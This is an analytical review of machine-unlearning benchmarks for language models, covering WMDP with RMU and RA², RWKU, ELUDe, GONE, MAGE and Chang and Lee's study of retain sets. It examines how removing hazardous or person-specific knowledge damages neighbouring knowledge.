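There are two published sets of results for *The WMDP Benchmark*. The first release had 4,157 questions and used an unlearning method called CUT, which steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. Further experiments showed that CUT worked by making the activations larger and that the direction did not matter. The final version therefore uses a random direction and calls the method RMU, though the name CUT remains in its conclusion. Both versions report the percentage accuracy of the chat model Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning.

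| | First version (CUT) | Final version (RMU) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5 → 29.3 | 63.7 → 31.2 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Computer security | 63 → 50 | 65 → 45 |
| All MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |

The scores before unlearning also differ between the two versions, by 2.8 points in college biology, so part of the change comes from the testing. But the first version shows less damage to neighbouring subjects. On the 144 college biology questions, the model lost one right answer in the first version and seven in the final one. Its computer security score fell by 13 and 20 points respectively. Claims that unlearning left college biology almost intact therefore rely on the first version. WMDP results below are from the final version unless stated otherwise.

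The researchers compared RMU with three older methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget text with training on random answers. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's predictions on the retain text and diverge from them on the forget text. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | College biology | Virology | Computer security | All MMLU | MT-Bench |
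|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 53.0 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 40.3 | 62.0 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

LLMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points and its WMDP-Bio score by only 4. After SCRUB, the model still answered half of the MMLU questions correctly, but its MT-Bench score of 1.43 means it could hardly hold a conversation. RMU did far better than LLMU, SCRUB and SSD on every measure except the two subjects closest to the target, where it did the most damage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since RMU's designers adapted SCRUB and SSD from image classification.

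Larger models showed the same pattern. Virology accuracy fell from 57.2 to 22.3 percent in Yi-34B and from 50.0 to 34.3 percent in Mixtral-8x7B, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by 2.0 and 1.1 points respectively.

The chemical questions are a useful extra tier because the researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry. They were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. Zephyr scored 45.8 percent on these questions both before and after RMU. The questions resemble the forget questions in format and also concern weapons, so neither feature can explain the losses in virology and computer security, which more likely come from the subject matter.

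### How an average hides a lost subject

In the first version virology fell by 29.5 points and MMLU by 1.5. The size of the exam explains most of the contrast. EvalScope, a software package for testing language models, counts 14,042 test questions in MMLU, of which 166 are on virology. If the overall score pools all questions, the fall in virology lowers it by

$$\frac{166}{14{,}042}\times 29.5 = 0.35 \text{ points}.$$

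If the overall score is instead the average of the 57 subject scores, each subject counts equally and the effect is

$$\frac{1}{57}\times 29.5 = 0.52 \text{ points}.$$

A reader who saw only the overall score would take either figure for noise. Even a model that got every virology question wrong would lose only 0.6 points overall if all questions were pooled, and 0.9 if subjects were weighted equally. With equal weights, two subjects could fall from 58 percent to the guessing level of 25, and the overall score would drop by 1.2 points.

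By the same arithmetic, the damage was concentrated in a few subjects. In the final version, a fall of 1.0 point is about 140 questions, if the score pools questions across subjects. Virology lost 44 right answers, computer security 20, college biology 7 and college computer science 1. These four subjects contain under 4 percent of MMLU's questions but account for about half of the loss. The other 53 subjects lost about half a point on average. RMU was therefore quite precise across the whole exam but imprecise close to the target, and this imprecision is not visible in the overall score.

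### Was the loss of virology damage?

"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced RMU, describes the loss of accuracy on exam subjects close to the hazardous knowledge as damage. It says that the method "unlearns too much" and attributes this to using WikiText as the retain text.

But this loss is arguably intended. WMDP-Bio contains 228 questions on dual-use virology, and the three-level scheme includes expert-level virology in the knowledge to remove. A model that has lost knowledge of how viruses replicate is also less able to help somebody modify one. *The WMDP Benchmark* allows for some loss of this kind by suggesting that a developer could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virology researchers. On this view, the MMLU virology questions test knowledge that should be removed, so a low score on them is a success.

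The size of the fall counts against reading it as intended. Zephyr ended at 25.9 percent, close to guessing, so by this measure it lost the entire subject. Suppose half of the virology questions fell inside the target and RMU removed only the knowledge needed for those. If the model had known both halves equally well, its score would have ended near 39 percent. The whole fall can count as intended only if nearly all of introductory virology counts as hazardous. Mixtral's score of 34.3 percent fits the intended reading slightly better. That reading is even harder to defend for computer security, because the three-level scheme lists general computer security among the knowledge to keep. The plan to give researchers the original model makes the loss more acceptable, but the loss is still collateral damage.

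RMU also damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects, at least in some fields, when the subject being removed is not hazardous. In a side experiment, the researchers used it to remove selected school and professional subjects from Zephyr. Removing international law and professional law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which they meant to preserve, from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. Removing physics lowered mathematics from 34.6 to 29.2 percent, erasing more than half of the model's 9.6-point margin above guessing. Removing economics lowered econometrics by 4.4 points.

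Errors in MMLU's virology questions make the loss of knowledge harder to measure. *Are We Done with MMLU? (2024)* lists virology among the five subjects with the most errors and reports faults in 57 percent of the virology questions it analysed. On the sound questions alone, a version of Llama 3.1 rose from sixteenth place to first. GPT-4's scores in *The WMDP Benchmark* fit this finding, with 93.9 percent in college biology and 58.2 percent in virology. A knowledgeable model loses marks when the answer key is wrong, while a guessing model gets about 25 percent whatever the key. The recorded fall in Zephyr's score therefore probably understates how much virology it lost.

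Two kinds of evidence could settle more of the dispute. First, biosecurity experts could sort the 166 questions into hazardous and harmless without seeing any model's answers. If accuracy fell mainly on the hazardous questions, the removal was mostly intended; if it fell equally on both groups, RMU had removed virology as a subject. Second, the questions could be given to a model that never saw the hazardous text. Deep Ignorance trained one by filtering dual-use biology out of the pretraining data, along with an unfiltered model for comparison. If the filtered model still passed the virology questions, a model could evidently know the subject without the hazardous material. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the filter may also have removed harmless virology.

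Researchers have since developed better tests of the same damage. Some have asked the same unlearned Zephyr model open-ended questions, and RippleBench plots accuracy against distance from the hazardous knowledge instead of relying on a handful of exam subjects.

### RA²: harmless questions in hazardous company

The MMLU tiers test one subject at a time, but real prompts mix subjects. For example, a student may ask an easy biology question during a long discussion of laboratory safety. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) test what they call *forget-adjacent utility*, the ability to answer a harmless question when the prompt also contains something close to the removed subject. They measure it in three ways, all of which keep the correct answer the same.

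- **MMLU Perturbed** replaces one wrong option with a term from the forget set. A question about what a keloid is (a firm mass of scar tissue) gets "SARS-CoV-2" as option D.
- **WMDP→MMLU** puts a WMDP question and its answer in front of an MMLU question and scores only the reply to the MMLU question.
- **Bio-MNCP** puts a short label in front of an MMLU question, for example one about inventory accounting. One copy says "general biology" and the other "biosecurity risk".

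For Bio-MNCP they report accuracy under the hazardous label, together with a *cue gap*,

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[D(q^-)-D(q^+)\right],$$

where $q^-$ and $q^+$ are the same question under the hazardous and the harmless label. $D$ is the distance between the unlearned and the original model's scores for the four options, after subtracting each model's mean. A positive gap means that the hazardous label moves the unlearned model further from the original than the harmless label does.

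Ling and colleagues trace the problem to where RMU sends its activations. A random direction takes the activations on forget text to a region that ordinary text does not occupy. Later layers cannot make sense of them, and a harmless question that sets off some of the same features may end up there too. Their method, retain-anchored attraction (RA²), sends the activations towards those of ordinary text. It first runs WikiText through the model and picks 5,000 widely spread activation vectors at one layer, the *anchors*. For every token of forget text it finds the nearest anchors (three for Zephyr) and gives anchor $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, larger for closer ones. It then minimises

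$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big)\Big]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\|h_\theta-h_0\|^2,$$

where $u$ is the token's activation. The first term turns $u$ towards its anchors. The second resembles RMU's retain term, but it applies at a higher layer and keeps activations on WikiText as they were. The anchors shift slowly during training to follow the model.

The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the removal harder to undo.

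| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU | Bio-MNCP, hazardous label | Cue gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 1.44 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 | 2.54 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 | 0.60 |

Putting a WMDP question before an MMLU question lowered the original model's score by 2 points and RMU's by 27, so the odd prompt alone does little harm. RMU-LAT has the best MMLU score of the three unlearned models but the worst score on every forget-adjacent test, and it is at guessing level on WMDP→MMLU. KUDA, another method that works on activations, shows a more extreme gap, scoring 55.3 on MMLU and 22.9 on MMLU Perturbed, which changes only one wrong option in each question.

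Ling and colleagues isolated the cause by reversing the sign of the first term in RA², so that training pushed activations away from the anchors with the same strength. The scores on WMDP-Bio (32 to 31 percent) and MMLU (56.8 to 57.2 percent) barely changed, but MMLU Perturbed fell from 57 to 25 percent. Two models that score almost the same on the forget test and the world-knowledge check can therefore differ by 32 points on harmless questions that contain one hazardous word. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it holds whether or not RA² is a good method.

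The case for RA² itself is weaker. It still scored 14 points lower on WMDP→MMLU than on MMLU, and its advantage on WMDP→MMLU depends on a narrow range of settings. At two thirds of the default strength, it barely removed anything (WMDP-Bio stayed at 59 percent). At four thirds, where its forgetting came closest to RMU's, its WMDP→MMLU score dropped to 32.6, only 3 points above RMU's. Plain NPO scored 45.3 on WMDP→MMLU in a setting that brought WMDP down to 30 percent. That was better than RA² alone, though NPO's MMLU score was about 2 points lower. Adding the anchors to NPO raised both scores.

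Bio-MNCP seems to be a small test. Its single-run scores, such as 56.25, 48.44 and 53.12, are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that it has 64 question pairs and a margin of error of about 12 points. If so, RA²'s lead over the original model on that test amounts to two or three questions.

On the newer model Qwen3-8B, RA² kept more than RMU on all these tests, but the ordinary MMLU score fell as well, from 72.9 to 66.6 with RA² and to 57.3 with RMU. RMU had lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by only 2 points, so the drop on Qwen3 may be due as much to the settings as to the method.

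Ling and colleagues also used the Deep Ignorance models as a reference. In a t-SNE plot of answer probabilities on 3,000 WMDP→MMLU questions, RA² lay closer to the filtered and unfiltered models than any other unlearned model did. This comparison is at most suggestive, because t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve distances between groups.

These experiments add a third possible explanation of the virology result. The RMU model correctly answered "chlorophyll" when asked what makes plants green. When the same question followed a preface about a biosecurity review, it wrote "This is a saaaa". The model still had the fact, but the preface stopped it from producing the answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget text brought the WMDP-Cyber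 score back up. Zephyr may likewise still have some of the virology it appears to have lost, but be unable to use it when the prompt is about viruses.

The standard MMLU prompt opens with a line that names the subject, so every virology question follows the word "virology". A tester could put the same questions under a neutral heading and see whether the score recovers. Bio-MNCP suggests that the heading alone explains little of the drop, since the "biosecurity risk" label left RMU within 3 points of the original model. However, the virology questions are also full of such words, which would remain under a neutral heading.

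## RWKU: people and facts connected to a famous person

A model learns about a TOFU author from 20 question-and-answer pairs, and the tester has all of them. It learns about Stephen King from his novels, reviews, interviews, film credits and many passing mentions. Nobody can find all of that text, so nobody can retrain a model without it to use as a reference. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

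Facts about a real person are often also facts about other people. For example, Stanley Kubrick's film *The Shining* is an adaptation of Stephen King's novel. Suppose King asks a company to remove him from its model. The model should then be unable to answer "Who wrote the novel behind Kubrick's film?", because the answer is King, but it should still answer "Who directed *The Shining*?", which is about Kubrick's career. "Which novel did Kubrick film in 1980?" is harder to place, because the title belongs in both an account of Kubrick's work and a list of King's books. A correct answer counts as under-forgetting if the tester puts this question in the forget set, while a wrong answer counts as over-forgetting if the tester puts it in the neighbour set.

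Jin and colleagues define neighbouring knowledge as knowledge closely related to the target but not entirely contained in it. For example, a model that forgets Stephen King should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. They chose people as targets partly because they expected a person to have clearer boundaries than a subject like biosecurity. That is probably true, but it is unclear under their definition whether a question about the source of Kubrick's film tests neighbouring knowledge.

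### The benchmark

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) takes its 200 targets from a YouGov ranking of the most famous people of all time, keeping those with the most Wikipedia page views. Most models already contain knowledge about these people, so RWKU, unlike TOFU, doesn't need to train them on any facts first.

The 13,131 forget questions consist of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial questions. The adversarial questions are meant to draw out knowledge that the model appears to have lost, for example by asking it to play a historian or switching to French.

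RWKU draws its neighbours from the links on each target's Wikipedia page, filtered by popularity and by GPT-4's analysis. GPT-4 then wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those that Llama-3-8B could answer. The result is 11,379 neighbour questions (5,846 fill-in-the-blank and 5,533 plain), or about 57 per target. RWKU scores answers to both the forget and the neighbour questions by ROUGE-L recall.

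The utility set draws on five existing tests:

- **General ability:** MMLU, with 171 questions per target, or three per subject if they are spread evenly.
- **Reasoning:** BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.
- **Factuality:** TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer to a trivia question.
- **Fluency:** the variety of word sequences in the model's replies to AlpacaEval instructions.

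RWKU supplies no training text for forgetting or retention. In the main experiments, the original model generates passages about the target, and the unlearning method trains on them. The neighbour questions are used only for testing, whereas TOFU's retain tier is easier because methods can train on its questions during unlearning.

### Forget, neighbour and utility scores

Jin and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and four other methods. In-context unlearning only instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. Representation engineering shifts the model's activations while it answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer invented facts about the person to real ones. Rejection tuning trains it to reply that it does not know the answer. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over 100 people. The researchers removed knowledge of one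 person at a time.

| | Forget | Neighbours | MMLU | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 | 706 |
| In-context unlearning | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 705 |
| Representation engineering | 34.8 | 42.6 | 64.8 | 26.3 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 704 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 705 |
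| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 726 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 712 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 59.3 | 588 |

The MMLU score never fell by more than 2.1 points, while the neighbour score fell by 12 to 48 points. A tester with only the forget questions and MMLU would have called all six methods targeted. They also could not have distinguished gradient ascent from DPO, which have identical forget scores and almost identical MMLU scores but differ by 24 points on neighbours.

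A model's neighbour score can fall even when the model has kept the knowledge. In-context unlearning changes none of the model's weights, yet the neighbour score fell by 35 points, so the model must have withheld or garbled facts it still had. Rejection tuning had a similar effect. Its score fell from 85 to 46 on plain neighbour questions, but only from 96 to 87 on neighbour sentences with blanks. The training had taught the model to refuse questions, but it still completed sentences about the same people and things. Both failures matter to users, but only lost knowledge would be hard to restore.

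TriviaQA is as far from the targets as MMLU, but scores on it fell much more. After DPO, the factuality score fell by about half and the neighbour score by 39 percent. These proportions are only roughly comparable because the two sets are scored differently, but the drop on the seemingly remote set was at least as large as the drop on the nearby one. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop in factuality to DPO's training, which rewards the model for making things up. Unlike MMLU, TriviaQA resembles the forget questions in requiring the model to produce a name or a short fact instead of choosing an option.

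The training text also matters. When gradient ascent used the target's Wikipedia page instead of passages generated by the model, the forget score was almost the same (41.4), but the neighbour score fell 11 points to 68.1. A Wikipedia page about one person also contains facts about others, and gradient ascent raises the model's error on those facts too.

With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, gradient ascent removed less of the target knowledge (61.3) and did less harm to neighbouring knowledge (85.3). When used to unlearn several people at once, gradient ascent began to collapse at 30 people.

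### Other ways of choosing neighbours

RWKU's links and filters favour well-known neighbours. A model probably holds facts about them more firmly than facts about a minor colleague, so the benchmark may understate the damage to knowledge about obscure people. The benchmark also misses people who resemble the target but aren't linked from the target's page.

Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, built ELUDe, a dataset with 20 very popular targets and their neighbours. Each target's neighbours are the ten people with the most page views among those whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. Because the lists overlap, there are 144 different neighbours. GPT-4o generated 90,954 questions from the neighbours' pages, far more per neighbour than RWKU has.

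This choice should detect damage to the model's knowledge about people closely connected to the target, such as a spouse or a rival, but it excludes every place, film and book. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) point out in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* that requiring mutual links excludes more than it may seem to. The page of the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi links to Florence, where he was born, but Florence's page does not link back. Florence would therefore be ineligible even if ELUDe accepted places.

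Choi and colleagues also train on most of the neighbour questions and hold back a tenth for testing. If they split the data by question rather than by person, as their description suggests, every neighbour in the test also appears in training. The test could then show whether the model kept other facts about those neighbours, but not whether it kept facts about neighbours left out of training.

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Wikipedia Person Unlearning data, which has 100 lesser-known people as targets. One is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, born in Rantzau. A model should forget his birthplace but remember that Rantzau is in Holstein, although both facts appear on his Wikipedia page. The 1,826 *hard-retain* questions cover pages linked to the targets' pages, and GPT-4 was instructed not to write any question that depends on knowing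 the target. Another 493 *general-retain* questions cover popular people such as Elon Musk.

Hard-retain questions are a good test for methods that train on a person's whole page, because they ask about things mentioned in the same text the model is being trained to forget. Liu and colleagues found that gradient ascent damaged this knowledge and often produced gibberish. Their own method first changes the name in the text to other people's names and records the model's predictions. It then trains the model to make those predictions under the original name, which is meant to disturb only facts tied to that name. This method preserved most of the other knowledge without any retain data.

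The headline utility score makes the damage hard to locate because it combines hard-retain and general-retain results in one harmonic mean. It then divides that mean by the best method's result, so a score of 100 means only that no other method did better, and the model may still have lost knowledge.

The Wikipedia Person Unlearning data excludes celebrities and former US presidents because Liu and colleagues thought that knowledge about them is connected to too much else to remove without damaging the model. Bushipaka and colleagues make the same objection to RWKU and add that realistic requests would come from people with a moderate online presence. This is a fair criticism of RWKU as a simulation of privacy requests, but a model knows few facts about obscure people. The Wikipedia Person Unlearning data has about 5 forget questions per person, against 66 in RWKU, so its results for any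 one person are very noisy.

A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as Einstein, *won*, Nobel Prize. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) removes single facts of this kind from a model and tests whether it keeps other facts about the same subject. For example, a model that must forget Einstein's prize may have to keep his place of birth. The retained fact must use an unrelated kind of relation, and its object (here, the birthplace) must be more than three links from the forgotten object (the prize), so that the model cannot work out one fact from the other.

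GONE would detect when a method erases everything about Einstein to remove one fact. RWKU cannot test for this because its target is everything the model knows about a person. But GONE's retained facts would not reveal damage to knowledge about other physicists, or about anything within three links of the forgotten object.

GONE can also count unintended forgetting as success on its multi-step questions. Suppose the model must forget who directed a certain film, and a question asks for the nationality of the film's director. A wrong answer counts as successful forgetting, even if the model failed because it lost the director's nationality, which nobody asked it to forget. GONE excludes citizenship and other relations in these chains from its retained facts, so it cannot distinguish this failure from forgetting who directed the film.

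Its retention score is also odd. Dahal and colleagues kept only questions that the models had answered correctly, yet Llama-3-8B's ROUGE on the retained facts was 0.73 before unlearning and 0.94 after NPO. NPO cannot have taught the model these facts, so the rise probably comes from a change in how it words its answers. A change that large could hide a real loss of knowledge.

Bushipaka and colleagues sort neighbours into two groups. *Direct* neighbours have a stated connection to the target, as Florence has to Varchi. *Indirect* neighbours share a profession, period or theme with the target, as Petrarch does with Varchi, but need not be connected to him. TOFU's other invented authors are indirect neighbours, while RWKU and the Wikipedia Person Unlearning data test direct ones. Testing only one group would miss damage to the other, such as lost knowledge about Florence or worse performance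 on Italian humanists in general.

One study added indirect neighbours to 20 targets from the Wikipedia Person Unlearning data by asking Llama-3.3-70B for people in the same profession. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct neighbours, indirect neighbours or an equal mix as retain data. On a mixed test set, utility was consistently higher after training on indirect neighbours than on direct ones, with the largest gap for the gradient difference method. Overall utility was 0.73 before unlearning. With direct neighbours, it fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 targets.

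Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that diverse neighbours give a better balance between forgetting and utility, but the evidence is mixed. The equal mix helped the preference-based methods keep more knowledge for individual targets, but it did not beat both single types overall. The indirect set was also three times as large as the direct one, which could explain the indirect set's advantage. The test set combines direct, indirect and general questions in one score, so it cannot show which kind of neighbour each training set protected.

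Their results on sampling are clearer. With 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions, TOFU's practice of drawing one retain example for each forget example removed very little in four passes. Using the whole retain set and repeating the forget questions worked much better. Pairing each target with its own neighbours, which they call modular sampling, improved forgetting by a further 12 percent with DPO but only slightly with NPO.

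### RWKU in 2026

Newer methods still damage neighbouring knowledge in RWKU. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Phi-3-Mini unlearn 20 people. They tested three versions of a reward for answers that avoided a list of forbidden names and phrases. The score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about these people fell from 0.66 to between 0.35 and 0.38. On those about neighbouring knowledge, it fell from 0.60 to between 0.46 and 0.47, while the MMLU score stayed at 0.68.

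They conclude that their two new rewards speed up forgetting without degrading neighbouring knowledge. This is true relative to the older reward, but neighbouring knowledge did degrade relative to the untouched model. The standard deviation of the neighbour score also rose from 0.13 to more than 0.21, so the damage must have been much greater for some people's neighbours than for others'. The forbidden lists may be part of the cause. King's list includes *The Shining*, so training discourages the model from naming a film that is also relevant to questions about Kubrick and the actor who played Torrance.

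Dahal and colleagues tested their method, NEDS, on both GONE and RWKU. NEDS extends NPO with training on facts close to the target. On GONE, Llama-3-8B's score on retained facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.70, but on RWKU its neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 57.7. They attribute the larger drop to RWKU's lack of a clear boundary between a target and its neighbours. That cannot be the whole reason, because gradient ascent with full fine-tuning had made the model forget more on the same questions (41.9, against 50.9 for NEDS) while keeping a neighbour score of 79.0.

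A likelier reason is that, for RWKU, Dahal and colleagues used examples from the utility benchmarks as NEDS's retain data instead of neighbours, which left the neighbours unprotected. This also makes the method's good factuality score of 55.3 hard to interpret, since that score comes from the same benchmarks.

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether neighbour data would have helped. Their system, MAGE, starts with only a person's name. It repeatedly asks the model about the person, records which people and things keep coming up, and links them in a *memory graph*. It then uses the graph to write forget questions, whose answer is the target, and neighbour questions, whose answer is someone else. When the target is Taylor Swift, the answer to one neighbour question is Ed Sheeran.

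One experiment tried to remove knowledge of eight people from Llama-2-7B. The forget questions were the same each time, and the retain data was either MAGE's neighbour questions or general Wikipedia text. The neighbour score before unlearning was 0.690.

| Method | Retain data | Forget | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Wikipedia text | 0.483 | 0.564 |
| Gradient difference | Neighbour questions | 0.486 | 0.584 |
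| Gradient ascent with KL regularisation | Wikipedia text | 0.535 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent with KL regularisation | Neighbour questions | 0.541 | 0.616 |

Neighbour data did slightly better with both methods. It prevented about 15 percent of the loss that occurred with Wikipedia text, and the models trained on it also forgot a little less. With eight people and no error bars, a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. Plain gradient ascent, which used no retain data, reached a similar forget score (0.537) and a higher neighbour score (0.638), but with a different learning rate and number of passes.

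Choi and colleagues had reported a much clearer benefit. Adding neighbours to general instructions in training significantly improved retention, while forgetting and general benchmark scores hardly changed. The two results are compatible if training mostly protects the particular neighbours it includes. ELUDe takes its training and test questions from the same set of neighbours, whereas MAGE chose its neighbours without reference to RWKU's test. Peleg and colleagues found that accuracy rose on retain questions used in training and fell on held-out ones, which fits this explanation.

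MAGE's results also show the contrast between MMLU and TriviaQA. After NPO on MAGE's forget questions without retain data, the neighbour score fell from 0.69 to 0.40 and TriviaQA from 0.41 to 0.17, while MMLU only fell from 0.42 to 0.41. MAGE's forget questions read like trivia ("Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?"), so the model may have become worse at answering that kind of question about anyone. Neighbours chosen by subject cannot test this explanation, because it depends on the form of the question.

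## Chang and Lee's study: questions built like the forgotten ones

The neighbour sets in TOFU, RWKU and ELUDe all rest on the assumption that unlearning does most harm to the knowledge closest in meaning to the target. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a common reason for expecting damage nearby. Forget and retain questions have similar distributions, so training that makes right answers to forget questions less likely also makes right answers to retain questions less likely. This explanation doesn't establish which kind of similarity matters.

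Bushipaka and colleagues give the example of a model that has to forget the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?". The question "When was Donald Trump born?" has the same form but an unrelated subject. A question about Petrarch's poems is closer in subject but has a different form. If closeness in meaning determines the damage from unlearning, the model should do worse on the Petrarch question than on the Trump question. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared whole sets of such questions and concluded that similarity of form matters more.

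### Building the neighbour sets

In their main experiment, Chang and Lee tried to make Llama-3-8B forget the answers to 150 questions about real people. The *entity* neighbour set has 182 questions about people closely linked to the targets, and the *domain* neighbour set has 150 about people in the same profession. The *syntactically similar neighbour set* has 212 questions about other people, worded in the same sentence forms as the forget questions.

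To build this last set, a language model replaced names, dates, titles and organisations with a placeholder. "What year did Michael Crichton graduate from Harvard Medical School?" became "What year did {X} graduate from {X}?". Chang and Lee grouped the masked questions by *Levenshtein similarity*, kept groups of at least three, and had a model fill the templates with other names. The similarity of two strings is

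$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Two questions count as similar at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. Every entity and domain question had to be different in this sense from the forget questions.

Masking the names raises the similarity between the Varchi question and the Trump question from 0.58 (13 edits over 31 characters) to 1, because the masked questions are identical.

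"Syntactic" is a loose name for this measure, which compares characters and does not account for grammar. "When was {X} born?" scores 0.89 against "Where was {X} born?" but only 0.61 against "When did {X} die?", although each is a short question about a single event in a person's life.

Chang and Lee tested four methods without retain data: gradient ascent, NPO, rejection tuning (IDK), and a version of DPO that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" replies to the real answers. They tuned each method until its forget efficacy, which rises as scores on the forget questions fall, had increased from 0.30 to between 0.65 and 0.75. This keeps a method from appearing to preserve other knowledge merely because it forgot little.

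Chang and Lee's utility score averages ROUGE, answer probability, the share of answers that a separate model judges consistent with the reference, and the similarity in meaning between the model's answers before and after unlearning. This similarity is 1 by definition before unlearning, so a correct answer in new words can lower the score slightly.

### How far each set fell

The table gives the percentage of utility that each set lost, calculated from the published scores.

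| | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| IDK | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

The same-form set lost the most under every method. It also started highest (0.770, against 0.712 and 0.727 for the other two) and ended lowest, so its loss was the largest in absolute terms as well as in percentages. The entity and domain sets fell about equally, which suggests that the choice between linked people and people in the same profession matters less than benchmark designers thought.

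The subject neighbours still lost at least 42 percent. Chang and Lee had no comparison set that differed from the forget questions in both subject and form, so we can't tell how much of that loss came from closeness in subject rather than general damage. The losses under IDK and DPO probably include many refusals, as with rejection tuning in RWKU. The tables give no error bars. Chang and Lee tested all four methods on the same questions, so the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent tests would be.

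A smaller experiment on TOFU is harder to interpret. Llama-2-7B had to forget 40 answers, and the two neighbour sets had 34 questions each. Chang and Lee write that scores again fell more on the same-form set than on the domain set, but their published scores contradict this. Under gradient ascent, the same-form set lost 35 percent and the domain set lost 42 percent. The losses were 42 and 55 percent under DPO, 64 and 70 percent under IDK, and 61 percent for both sets under NPO. Swapped column headings would explain the contradiction, but as printed, the scores are evidence against the claim.

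Chang and Lee also asked questions of the same form about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Questions about people lost less than those in the other four categories, both under gradient ascent (51 percent against 79 to 84 percent) and under IDK (77 percent against 86 to 91 percent). On the usual assumption, they should have lost the most, because the forgotten questions were also about people. DPO showed no clear difference.

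This result is striking but needs checking. The printed scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to three decimals in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error. The model also scored lower on those categories before unlearning, and less firmly learned facts may have been easier to lose.

### Wording, or the kind of fact?

The questions about Varchi and Trump have similar wording, and both ask for a date of birth. Questions built from the same template usually ask for the same kind of fact, so either the shared wording or the shared kind of fact could spread the damage.

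In Chang and Lee's paraphrasing experiment, GPT-4o reworded the questions in a same-form set and a different-form set, and the researchers kept only those with three rewordings that the original model answered correctly. After gradient ascent, utility fell by 56 percent on the reworded same-form questions and 49 percent on the reworded different-form questions. The gap between the two drops was 9 points under NPO, 3 under DPO and 2 under IDK. It came entirely from the same-form set's higher starting score, since the two sets ended almost level (0.310 and 0.313 after gradient ascent).

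Chang and Lee conclude that the effect of syntactic similarity extends beyond surface wording, and that sensitivity to meaning also plays a part. But the kind of fact requested could still explain the effect, because "What is Donald Trump's date of birth?" still asks for a date of birth. A better test would compare questions that share the wording but ask for another kind of fact with questions that ask for the same kind of fact in other words.

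Chang and Lee looked for a mechanism by measuring the size of each question's gradient, which describes how the model's error on that question would change with each weight. They measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As they ran gradient ascent on one group of questions, the norms rose faster for other questions in the same form than for questions in a different form.

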